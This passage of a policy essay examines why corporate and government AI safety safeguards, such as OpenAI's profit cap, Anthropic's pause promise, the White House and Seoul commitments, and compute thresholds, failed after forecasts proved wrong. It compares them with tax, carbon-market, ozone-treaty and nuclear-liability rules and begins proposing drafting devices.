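More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law. President Biden's executive order made some reporting compulsory, but only for fifteen months. California's law now requires companies to report on some new models, but not, for example, to reward people who find flaws. The companies did not say whether a state law would end the commitments, or whether each commitment would end separately when a law covered its subject.

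This forecast was wrong at the federal level, and statements from the time show that the White House held it. The error should have done little harm, because the companies' commitments were to last until regulation arrived, not until a set date, so a delay would only extend them. But because the commitments were meant to be temporary, nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

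### Scores for the White House commitments

The most thorough check was an academic paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

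The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

| Promise | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies did | Companies have commercial reasons to do this anyway |
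| Help people recognize AI-generated images and sound | 92% on average | 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies did | OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
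| Help citizens understand AI | No company did | One of the vaguest promises |

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, so the 17 percent may understate what they do. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it. If researchers looking for such a programme couldn't find one, it probably didn't exist or wasn't much use.

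Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, even if that model was not powerful enough for the commitments to apply. An original signatory whose best model never surpassed GPT-4 had not promised to publish a report on it, but could still lose points for not doing so. The scores are therefore a better guide to how the companies behaved than to whether they kept their commitments.

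Earlier, less formal reviews reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review after the first year, described adherence as "patchy". MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, its review found progress on testing, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting.

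No failed forecast explains most of the low scores. A company could have set up a reward programme in 2023 whatever Congress did and whichever model was in the lead. The commitments' vague wording explains some of the low scores, since reasonable people can disagree about what it takes to "empower" a safety team. But companies had fifteen months or more, and even the best left five indicators unmet. It is hard to say how much the commitments achieved, because some companies would have done part of this work anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they have done to keep each one.

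### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, the day Fortune published Kahn's article, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. A few more companies joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would identify the point at which severe risks from a model became intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below that point. If it could not keep them below it, it would not develop or deploy the model.

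Unlike most of the White House commitments, this one had a deadline and called for a document that anyone could look for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so the deadline didn't prompt those. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework later in 2024. The deadline very likely influenced the timing of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, which all published theirs in February 2025, in the final days before the summit or as it opened.

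Elon Musk's xAI missed the deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months, but it didn't publish the final version until August. Mistral AI, from the country hosting the summit, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI had not published frameworks by the deadline. A framework is perhaps ten or twenty pages long, and nothing unexpected happened in those nine months to make one harder to write, so these companies simply failed to do what they had promised.

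The frameworks vary in how strict they are. Most cover help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and several add AI that can automate AI research. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. That is a strict response, but the word "uniquely" could mean it rarely applies, because if rivals already offer models that could do the same, Meta can argue that its own model adds nothing unique. One of xAI's tests for the risk of losing control of a model was whether it lied less than half the time on a particular benchmark, which seems a low bar.

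The Seoul commitments, like Anthropic's policy, assumed that companies could tell when a model crossed a threshold and would stop even if their rivals didn't. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which made it hard to see how it could still keep its Seoul commitment to stop. Unlike xAI's lateness, that failure involved a wrong expectation.

Governments may also have given safety less priority than the summit hosts expected. Making the Paris summit the deadline suggests that the hosts expected safety to be high on the agenda there, although a statement from them would be stronger evidence. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The companies that had missed the deadline faced no penalty.

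Even so, the frameworks are the most lasting result of the three sets of promises. SB 53, which California's legislators debated in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the legislators knew that several of these companies already had one. Since January 2026, large developers covered by the law can no longer put off publishing a framework as xAI did. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds, so a weak framework can still comply. Pachocki wants policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

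## What the cases share and where they differ

Nine of the ten safeguards below depended on an assumption that proved wrong. OpenAI appears to have broken the tenth, its computing pledge, without any such assumption failing.

| Safeguard | Premise | Written down at the time? | How it failed | Who could change it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | AGI would cost about $10 billion, and one company might dominate | In part: OpenAI wrote of "billions of dollars" | OpenAI removed it | OpenAI, if two attorneys general did not object | Ordinary shares, 26 percent of them for the nonprofit |
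| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist (2018) | One project would be clearly ahead | Only in the wording of the promise | No clear leader appeared | OpenAI | A looser statement about working with other AGI efforts |
| Microsoft's exclusion from AGI (2019) | People would recognize AGI when it arrived | No | Nobody could say clearly when it applied | OpenAI and Microsoft together | Mostly fixed dates |
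| American threshold of 10^26 operations | The most capable models would use the most compute | In part: California wanted to "track the frontier" | Some frontier models fell below it | State legislatures | Nothing yet |
| European threshold of 10^25 operations | The Commission would update it as methods improved | Yes, in Article 51 | It covers mediocre models and can miss better ones | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Nothing yet |
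| EU risk levels based on purpose (2021 draft) | An AI system has a particular use | Only in the design | General-purpose models have no particular use | Parliament and the Council | An added chapter on general-purpose models |
| EU start dates for high-risk rules | Technical standards would be ready by April 2025 | Yes, in the Commission's request | The standards were late | Parliament and the Council | Dates 12 to 16 months later |
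| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Tests would show when a model was dangerous, and governments would help | In part | Anthropic dropped it | Anthropic | Risk Reports, public goals and narrow duties to delay |
| White House commitments (2023) | Congress would pass binding rules | Yes | No federal law followed, and nobody had arranged to check on the companies | The companies | State laws, in part |
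| OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge (2023) | None that clearly failed | Not applicable | The team reportedly never got close to its share | OpenAI | Nothing: OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge |

### Which premises failed

Premises about measurement failed most often. The Microsoft clause, both compute thresholds and Anthropic's pause all needed a test or quantity to separate dangerous models from safe ones, or AGI from earlier systems. Only the profit cap depended heavily on a sum of money, and only the European start dates depended on a schedule, though forecasts about money and dates get more attention. Ten cases are too few for the count to mean much, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that nearly every safeguard needs a trigger, whatever else it assumes.

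Errors were easier for outsiders to spot when the premise had been written down. The Commission had given the standards bodies a deadline, so anyone could see in April 2025 that the bodies had missed it, and the Commission proposed new dates seven months later. California's legislators never wrote down their assumption that frontier models would always take more than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders learned that it was wrong only when Anthropic chose to tell them.

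The forecasts were wrong in both directions. OpenAI needed far more money than it had expected in 2019, but some of Anthropic's frontier models took less training compute than American lawmakers had assumed. Both can be true because OpenAI also spends money on serving hundreds of millions of users, while the compute threshold is based only on the operations used to train one model. Someone who concluded from the profit cap that every number should have been higher might also have raised the compute thresholds, as Erben and colleagues recommended in Europe, and the thresholds would then have covered fewer of the best models.

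Expectations about governments were more consistently wrong, and always too optimistic. Congress passed no law to replace the White House commitments, and more than two years after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission has not updated its threshold. EU lawmakers moved faster on the Digital Omnibus, which eased the burden on companies, and adopted it within about eight months of the Commission's proposal.

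Some of this government help may still come, but late. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's earlier decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

### Who changed the rules and who gained

Companies removed or replaced the four safeguards they controlled: the profit cap, the promise to stop and assist, the Microsoft clause and the promise to pause. Each change gave them more freedom. Public bodies controlled the two compute thresholds, had little to gain by changing them, and left them unchanged.

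*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as "failing" on four dimensions and "strained" on the other two. It objects that companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. The paper gives companies some credit for being able to correct their own mistakes, but concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate them as failing there too, since nobody outside the companies enforces the corrections.

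The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

This pattern doesn't prove that the companies acted in bad faith. A company bound by a promise usually gains by dropping it, but it is also the first to learn that the promise isn't working. Anthropic's staff saw the ambiguous test results before anyone else did, and OpenAI's executives negotiated directly with reluctant investors. A company acting on good information would often change the same rule at about the same time as one acting out of self-interest.

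### Whether the forecast was a pretext

A sceptic would say that companies would have dropped these safeguards anyway because of money or competition, and that they cite failed forecasts because being surprised sounds better than breaking a promise. How convincing this is depends on the forecast behind each safeguard.

The sceptic is right about the motive in the case of capital. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion, capping returns at 10 times the amount invested would have cost investors more than $1 trillion if the company had raised only $10 billion, but nothing if it had raised $500 billion. Investors therefore had the most to gain from removing the cap if the 2019 forecast was right.

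Investors would have wanted the change even if the forecast had been right, but they would have had little power to insist on it, because a company that needs no more money can refuse. The forecast was wrong, and OpenAI's need for hundreds of billions of dollars let investors set conditions, as SoftBank did in 2025.

When a safeguard depends on a forecast about rivals, competition and a failed forecast can be the same explanation for dropping it. If Anthropic dropped its promise because its competitors wouldn't stop, then its hope that they would was mistaken. A sceptic who blames competition rather than the forecast has to show that Anthropic never really held that hope. There is some evidence that it didn't. METR, which helped develop policies of this kind, suggested in 2023 that companies leave themselves a way to continue if others rushed ahead, and the first version of Anthropic's policy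 had a narrow clause for such an emergency. Anthropic clearly foresaw the problem, though the narrowness of the clause suggests that it thought the problem unlikely.

Companies can also always use competition as an excuse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines companies that judge their models by how much danger those models add to what competitors' models already pose, and argues that the practice needs closer scrutiny. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist. If any one of them withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk. But if all five withdrew their models, most of the risk would disappear.

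A company that blames governments for doing too little has some influence over what they do. Williams and Freund wrote that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was. Amodei has since pushed harder. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November he proposed legislation that would include independent testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to develop the next one.

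This is what we would expect from a company that really wanted governments to act. However, Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei made his first appeal while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so Amodei's proposals may hurt Anthropic less than they seem to.

The pretext explanation can also be partly right. In the Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers postponed the rules that depended on the late standards, but they also relaxed some rules that did not depend on them.

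### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

A statement made before the pressure arose is more convincing than one made afterwards. It also helps to know whether a revision left the reviser worse off, since self-interest can't easily explain one that did. If a comparable safeguard survived the same pressure, the pressure alone doesn't explain why the other one didn't.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports the forecast explanation for the profit cap, because OpenAI described its capital needs in it more than five years before publicly arguing to remove the cap.

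The way OpenAI removed the cap fits the forecast explanation less well. OpenAI already had the money from its 2019 investors, so lifting their caps did not directly raise any more. If it had only needed capital, it could in principle have kept the old caps and sold uncapped shares to new investors. However, existing investors might have resisted a deal that favoured newcomers, and OpenAI wanted a simpler structure. The early investors may also have accepted fewer shares in exchange for having their caps lifted. But they and OpenAI's employees had a strong interest in the change whether or not it brought in new money.

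Musk made a similar accusation in court, claiming that executives including Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves by straying from OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The jury rejected his lawsuit, but the verdict doesn't establish how much the need for capital mattered compared with other motives. Musk, who founded a competing company, also had motives of his own.

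The most useful comparison is with nonprofit control of OpenAI. OpenAI had cited the same need for capital as a reason to end that control, but later raised money without ending it. The sceptic is therefore probably right that the need for capital was not the real obstacle to keeping nonprofit control. The cap itself has no such comparison, because no frontier AI company has raised hundreds of billions of dollars while limiting investors' returns.

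The evidence about Anthropic's promise to pause is more mixed. Anthropic acknowledged the measurement problem in October 2024, 16 months before it dropped the promise, so it did not invent the problem as an excuse. It also chose the more expensive option in May 2025 by adding the ASL-3 protections after an ambiguous result.

Even with perfect tests, Anthropic would have faced a long pause while its rivals continued developing AI, and it would probably have dropped the promise. The lack of limits that applied to all companies therefore seems to have mattered more than the ambiguous tests.

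Some of Anthropic's later revisions restrict the company. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The burden is modest, but a company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to accept it.

It is harder to say what Anthropic sacrificed by delaying its next model in November 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

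The delay may even have helped Anthropic, whose shares rose that day. The company had also been under pressure from people worried about AI safety, more than 100 of whom had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic chose the timing of this delay, whereas its old promise could have forced it to stop at the worst possible moment for its business.

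The pretext explanation hardly works for the compute thresholds. Before the EU threshold applied to anyone, the Act already listed algorithmic improvements as a reason to update it. Nobody has revised either threshold, so there are no revisers' motives to question. Developers want to train models efficiently whatever the law requires, because it saves money. Anthropic has even asked for a lower American threshold, which a company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to do.

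Commercial pressure may have done more to limit California's ability to correct its threshold, since legislators removed the attorney general's power to update it while weakening the bill amid industry lobbying.

The revenue test in the same law has held up better. Better methods can reduce the compute developers need, but are unlikely to lower their revenue, so $500 million still separates the largest companies from small ones. However, a developer has to meet both tests, so the law doesn't cover a company with high revenue that falls below the compute threshold.

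### Safeguards that held

People notice safeguards that fail, especially when a company announces that it is abandoning one, so a list of famous failures will make wrong forecasts look more destructive than they are. To measure the harm wrong forecasts do, we would also need to count the safeguards that survived a wrong forecast and those that failed without one.

| | Forecast wrong | Forecast right, or no forecast to blame |
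|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failed | Profit cap, promise to pause, 10^26 threshold | OpenAI's computing pledge, xAI's missed Seoul deadline |
| Safeguard held | Nonprofit control of OpenAI, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Reports on what models can do, which all 16 White House signatories published |

These examples show that all four combinations occur, but not how common each one is. The closest thing to a base rate comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored every White House signatory on every commitment rather than choosing cases by outcome. The average score was only a little over half, even though most of the commitments had not been undermined by a wrong forecast. A commitment that failed after a wrong forecast might therefore have failed anyway.

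Most of the companies with the best scores had signed early and belonged to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. This may mean that commitments work better for companies that take them seriously, or that the first companies to sign were already doing most of what they promised.

Some failures also go unnoticed. A compute threshold that no longer covers the best models looks the same on paper as one that works, and outsiders usually can't see developers' training figures. Other safeguards may therefore belong in the top left of the table.

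The two safeguards that survived a wrong forecast seem to have lasted for different reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. One reason to believe this is that following through would not be too burdensome. Anthropic wrongly expected a clear moment when a model became dangerous, but the ASL-3 protections were manageable enough to apply without one. Anthropic says it applied them alone and at reasonable cost.

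Competition may even strengthen these protections. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. But the ASL-3 protections have not yet faced a test as severe as the one that ended the promise to pause, and Anthropic narrowed their security requirements in the same month it activated them.

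A commitment is also more credible when someone else can enforce it. OpenAI had strong reasons to end nonprofit control, and its board could have approved the change, but two attorneys general had the legal power to challenge it. Investors also accepted continued nonprofit control more readily than OpenAI had suggested they would. This safeguard is largely untested too, because there is no public case of the nonprofit overruling the company on safety since the recapitalization.

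Anthropic's promise to pause had neither advantage. Keeping it could have meant stopping for years, and Anthropic needed nobody else's permission to withdraw it.

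## How tax, climate and nuclear rules handled wrong forecasts

Legislators were correcting rules built on wrong forecasts long before anyone regulated AI. We know roughly how four of these corrections turned out, in American tax law, the European carbon market, the ozone treaty and American nuclear law, because they are old enough. All four rules are still in force, so these cases are better evidence of how a correction works than of how often one succeeds.

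### The alternative minimum tax

In the late 1960s the US Treasury told Congress that 155 high-income people had paid no federal income tax. Congress introduced a minimum tax in 1969 and later developed it into the alternative minimum tax (AMT). The Joint Economic Committee's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2001) describes the AMT as a separate system alongside the regular income tax. People who might owe it calculate their tax twice, under different rules about income and deductions, and pay the higher amount.

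The alternative minimum tax (AMT) exempted a fixed number of dollars. It could keep affecting only a few rich people if prices and incomes hardly rose, or if Congress kept raising the exemption. The premise that one of these would happen is inferred from the tax's design, not from a forecast made at the time. Until 1981, Congress periodically passed laws to adjust the regular income tax for inflation. That year's tax act made the adjustments automatic but left out the AMT, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2016).

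Suppose a woman earns $100,000 and owes $18,000 in regular tax. The alternative minimum tax (AMT) is 26 percent of her income above a $40,000 exemption, or $15,600, so she pays the regular tax. Then prices and her salary both double. Her regular tax, which is adjusted for inflation, doubles to $36,000. But the AMT exemption is still $40,000, so her AMT rises to $41,600, and she has to pay it even though she is no richer than before. If the exemption had doubled too, her AMT would have been $31,200, and she would still have paid the regular tax.

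The alternative minimum tax (AMT) affected about 132,000 taxpayers in 1990 and 3.1 million in 2004. It was meant to limit tax avoidance, but people with children or in high-tax states were more likely to owe it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Reform* (2017).

Congress responded for years with temporary increases in the exemption, known as patches. A two-year patch passed in 2010 was estimated to cost $136.7 billion. When it ran out, roughly 34 million taxpayers stood to owe the AMT for 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2012). In early January 2013, Congress passed the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012, which permanently tied the exemption to inflation.

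The delay had made a permanent fix look very expensive. Official estimates compared it with what the law would raise if Congress did nothing, which put the cost at $1.816 trillion over ten years (Congressional Research Service, *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals*, 2013). Much of that was money the government had never collected, because Congress kept passing patches.

In 2014, 4.3 million tax returns included the AMT, or 2.9 percent of the total. This was far below 34 million but still about 32 times the number in 1990. Indexation stopped inflation from spreading the tax further but did not bring it back to its original target.

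A legislature could try to index a compute threshold to algorithmic progress in the same way, but it would have much worse data. The US government publishes an inflation figure every month, and economists who disagree with it usually differ by about a percentage point. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Even two moderate ones, threefold and sixfold a year, would produce thresholds eightfold apart after three years. Congress could also count the people its mistake affected, because the tax authorities see everyone's returns, whereas California has no such count of the models that fall below its threshold.

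### Europe's carbon permits

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations, factories and other large emitters to hand over a permit for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Companies can buy and sell permits, and a high price gives them a reason to pollute less. The price depends on how many permits governments issue compared with how much companies emit.

Governments lacked reliable emissions data for the first period, 2005 to 2007, and relied on estimates, which proved too high. Companies could not carry unused permits into the next period, so any spare permits would soon be worthless. The permit price fell almost to zero in 2007.

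From 2008 companies could save their spare permits, which kept the price from collapsing completely but let a surplus build up. The surplus had reached 1.75 billion permits by the start of 2013, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That was more than a year's worth, since emissions averaged about 1.5 billion tonnes a year from 2013 to 2025.

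The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* reports that the Commission links this surplus to the 2008 financial crisis. The recession, which nobody had planned for, cut emissions and so caused part of the surplus. Lawmakers caused another part by letting companies use about 1.1 billion international credits, which reward emission cuts in other countries, in place of permits.

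In 2015, when a permit cost well below €10, the EU agreed to create a Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year the Commission counts the permits in circulation at the end of the previous year, and a formula determines how many permits the reserve takes in or releases over the twelve months from September.

| Permits in circulation | What the reserve does |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Takes in 24 percent of that number |
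| 833 to 1,096 million | Takes in the number above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Fewer than 400 million | Releases 100 million |

The reserve takes permits out of upcoming government auctions, not from companies that already own them. The formula avoids a sudden jump at the upper threshold of 1,096 million permits, because 24 percent of that count and its excess over 833 million are both 263 million. Otherwise, a tiny change in the count could change the number withdrawn by millions, giving traders a reason to try to influence the count.

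At the end of 2024 there were 1,148 million permits in circulation, so the EU's Market Stability Reserve was due to take in 24 percent of them, or about 276 million. A year later there were 1,023 million, the first time the surplus had dropped below the upper threshold, according to Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026). The intake fell to 190 million without anyone having to forecast emissions or vote on the number.

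The surplus is now about 40 percent smaller than in 2013. Permit prices have risen to several times their 2015 level, but the EU also reduced the supply of new permits, so the reserve caused only part of the increase. The reserve's effect on emissions is harder to establish. The Commission says the trading system was the main reason EU emissions fell 39 percent between 1990 and 2024, but the system began only in 2005.

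The formula's own fixed numbers may also become outdated. As emissions fall, 833 million permits will cover a larger share of a year's pollution. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million, a total of 3.2 billion by the end of 2024. If permits became scarce, a reserve of 400 million could release 100 million a year for only four years. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the cancellations to make the market more stable and predictable, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026).

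AI regulators could not copy this formula without much better information. Companies in the trading system must report verified emissions by 31 March each year, and an official registry tracks every permit, so the Commission can publish the exact surplus. No registry records how much compute AI developers use, and outsiders misjudged Anthropic's figures until the company corrected them.

The EU also had time to repair the carbon market slowly. The reserve began operating six years after the surplus of 2013. If AI methods improved sixfold a year, a compute threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger would be more than 46,000 times too high after six years. Unlike surplus permits, which the EU can withdraw later, a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public.

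### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Halving their use soon turned out not to be enough, but the negotiators had allowed for this by including a way to tighten the schedule.

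Countries normally change a treaty by amendment, which can take years to ratify and binds only those that ratify it. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can instead "adjust" the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They must base the change on the scientific and technical assessments they carry out at least every four years, and they must circulate the proposal six months before they meet. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, according to the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

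The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can approve an adjustment. Originally, those two thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could have blocked any change. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties, according to the amendment published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

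Suppose 150 countries vote, 100 of them developing. If all 100 support an adjustment and the other 50 oppose it, the proposal has its two-thirds majority but still fails, because it also needs at least 26 of the other 50. A country that gives up its veto over binding rules might reasonably want this kind of protection.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings at which the parties adopted adjustments, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The parties agreed the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, less than three years after signing the treaty, and these were in force by 7 March 1991. Some adjustments change only a few words. Each developed country's limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a milder substitute for CFCs, depended partly on its past use of CFCs. In 1995 the parties tightened this limit by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" (UNEP,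 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

Countries have since ended nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The adjustments don't account for all of this progress, because the parties also passed amendments, which are still required to add a new chemical. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties adopted both adjustments and amendments, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

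The European Commission has a similar power over the AI Act's compute threshold. In principle, this power is easier to use because the Commission doesn't need agreement among well over a hundred countries. But the Commission has no regular assessment or meeting at which it must decide whether to use the power.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had an easier decision than AI regulators do. A tonne of CFCs does about as much damage in one decade as in another, so new evidence of harm was always a reason to use less. But AI developers get more capability from the same amount of computation every year, and experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should go up or down. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a developer told not to build a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

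### Nuclear liability

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, insurers had no experience of reactor accidents. By 1957 they offered about $60 million of cover per plant. *Nuclear Power* (Green, 1973), a law review article, reports that a 1957 government study estimated that a very unlikely worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. General Electric told Congress it would leave the business unless the law protected it.

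The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could get. The government added $500 million of cover, and the Act capped everyone's total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was 8 percent of the property damage in the worst case.

Congress meant government cover for reactors to be temporary. It was available only for reactors licensed before August 1967, because Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hoped that by then "the problems of reactor safety will be solved" and insurers could run "a sound program of their own". This premise was recorded unusually clearly, but the people who wanted nuclear power had a reason to describe its public support as temporary. Green, who worked on the 1954 law as a government lawyer, recalled a tacit understanding not to mention the liability problem until that law had passed.

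By 1965 insurers had agreed to raise their cover to only $74 million, while reactors had grown larger and could do more damage. Congress extended the Act to 1977, and the Joint Committee expressed much the same hope about what the industry would know by then.

Private insurance never caught up, and after six decades of experience insurers were covering each site for less in real terms than they had at the start. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report to Congress, puts the original $560 million at about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. At that rate, the insurers' original $60 million was worth about $540 million, while the cover they offered in 2019 was $450 million.

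In 1975 Congress found a different way to end the government's role. After a serious accident, every large reactor in the country would have to pay up to $5 million towards the damage, whoever was at fault. Cannon (1975), in *H.R. 8631*, a White House memo recommending that President Ford sign the bill, described this as a gradual transfer from government to private sources. If insurers cover P million dollars and there are n reactors, the government's share of the $560 million is

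G = 560 − P − 5n

and falls to zero once n reaches (560 − P)/5. In 1978, with $140 million of insurance and 63 reactors, the government would still have had to pay $105 million. When insurance rose to $160 million, the number needed was 80, and the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982. Congress had been right that the government could withdraw, but wrong about when and about who would replace it.

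Each reactor's maximum payment is now about $158 million, or $166 million with a surcharge, and the regulator adjusts it for inflation every five years. With 95 reactors and $500 million of insurance, about $16.3 billion is available for one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Act was originally meant to last ten years, and Congress has extended it five times. Arceneaux and colleagues' draft recommended another ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the Act as reactor technology changed. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065, which brings its total term to 108 years.

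No accident has tested the shared fund. Ordinary insurance covered the roughly $71 million paid out after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The worst accidents that Arceneaux and colleagues found in plant operators' risk studies would cost up to $56.8 billion off site, several times what the fund holds. Congress would then have to decide whether to pay the rest.

Critics think extending the cap did harm. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* (1990) argues that a ten-year cap would have had little effect on safety, but that a permanent one lets companies avoid treating the risk of an accident as a normal business cost. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 1978. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the licensing process remained strict and that an accident could bankrupt the plant's owner anyway. He also conceded that any figure for the cap would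 be arbitrary, given how little anyone knew about the risk.

The closest AI parallel is the White House commitments of 2023, which were also temporary but had no expiry date. Congress revisited Price-Anderson in 1965 and 1975 because the act was due to expire, and the second time it created the shared fund. The expiry date worked partly because a late renewal did little harm, since reactors that already had a licence stayed covered.

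The shared fund also depended on a regulator with the power to license every reactor and make payment a condition of running one. No American agency licenses AI models, so a developer could decline to join a similar fund. Congress could wait ten years between reviews because a reactor's licence lasted forty, but a frontier model may be out of date in a few months.

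## How to write a safeguard that survives a wrong forecast

The people drafting a safeguard can settle in advance what happens if its forecast is wrong. Seven drafting devices do this. Each would have changed at least one of the earlier cases, but each also gives somebody a new way to weaken the safeguard.

### Stating the premise and when to check it

The easiest protection to add is a sentence that states the forecast and sets a date or an amount at which someone has to check it. This guards against errors that insiders notice long before the public does.

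Suppose OpenAI had written in 2019 that its profit cap assumed it would raise about $10 billion, and that its board would publish a new estimate once investors had committed that much. Microsoft's early investments alone exceeded that amount, so the new estimate would probably have been due around early 2023. That was more than a year before OpenAI argued publicly for a new structure, and before the funding rounds of 2024 and 2025, whose terms penalized OpenAI for keeping the old structure. The board could have sold ordinary shares to new investors and kept the 2019 caps. It might have removed the caps anyway, but it would have had more time to decide and would have done so in public.

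A company that wants to escape its promise can base it on a premise that is bound to fail, such as "no competitor will release a similar model without testing it". Checking the premise should therefore lead to a published review, and the promise should stay in force until the review is finished.

### Tying the number to something measured

Indexing a threshold corrects for steady drift without a new decision, but only if the drafter picks the right measure. In March 2024, CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* estimated that the compute used for the largest models was doubling about every seven months, and algorithmic efficiency every eight to nine months. American lawmakers could have indexed the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations to either trend.

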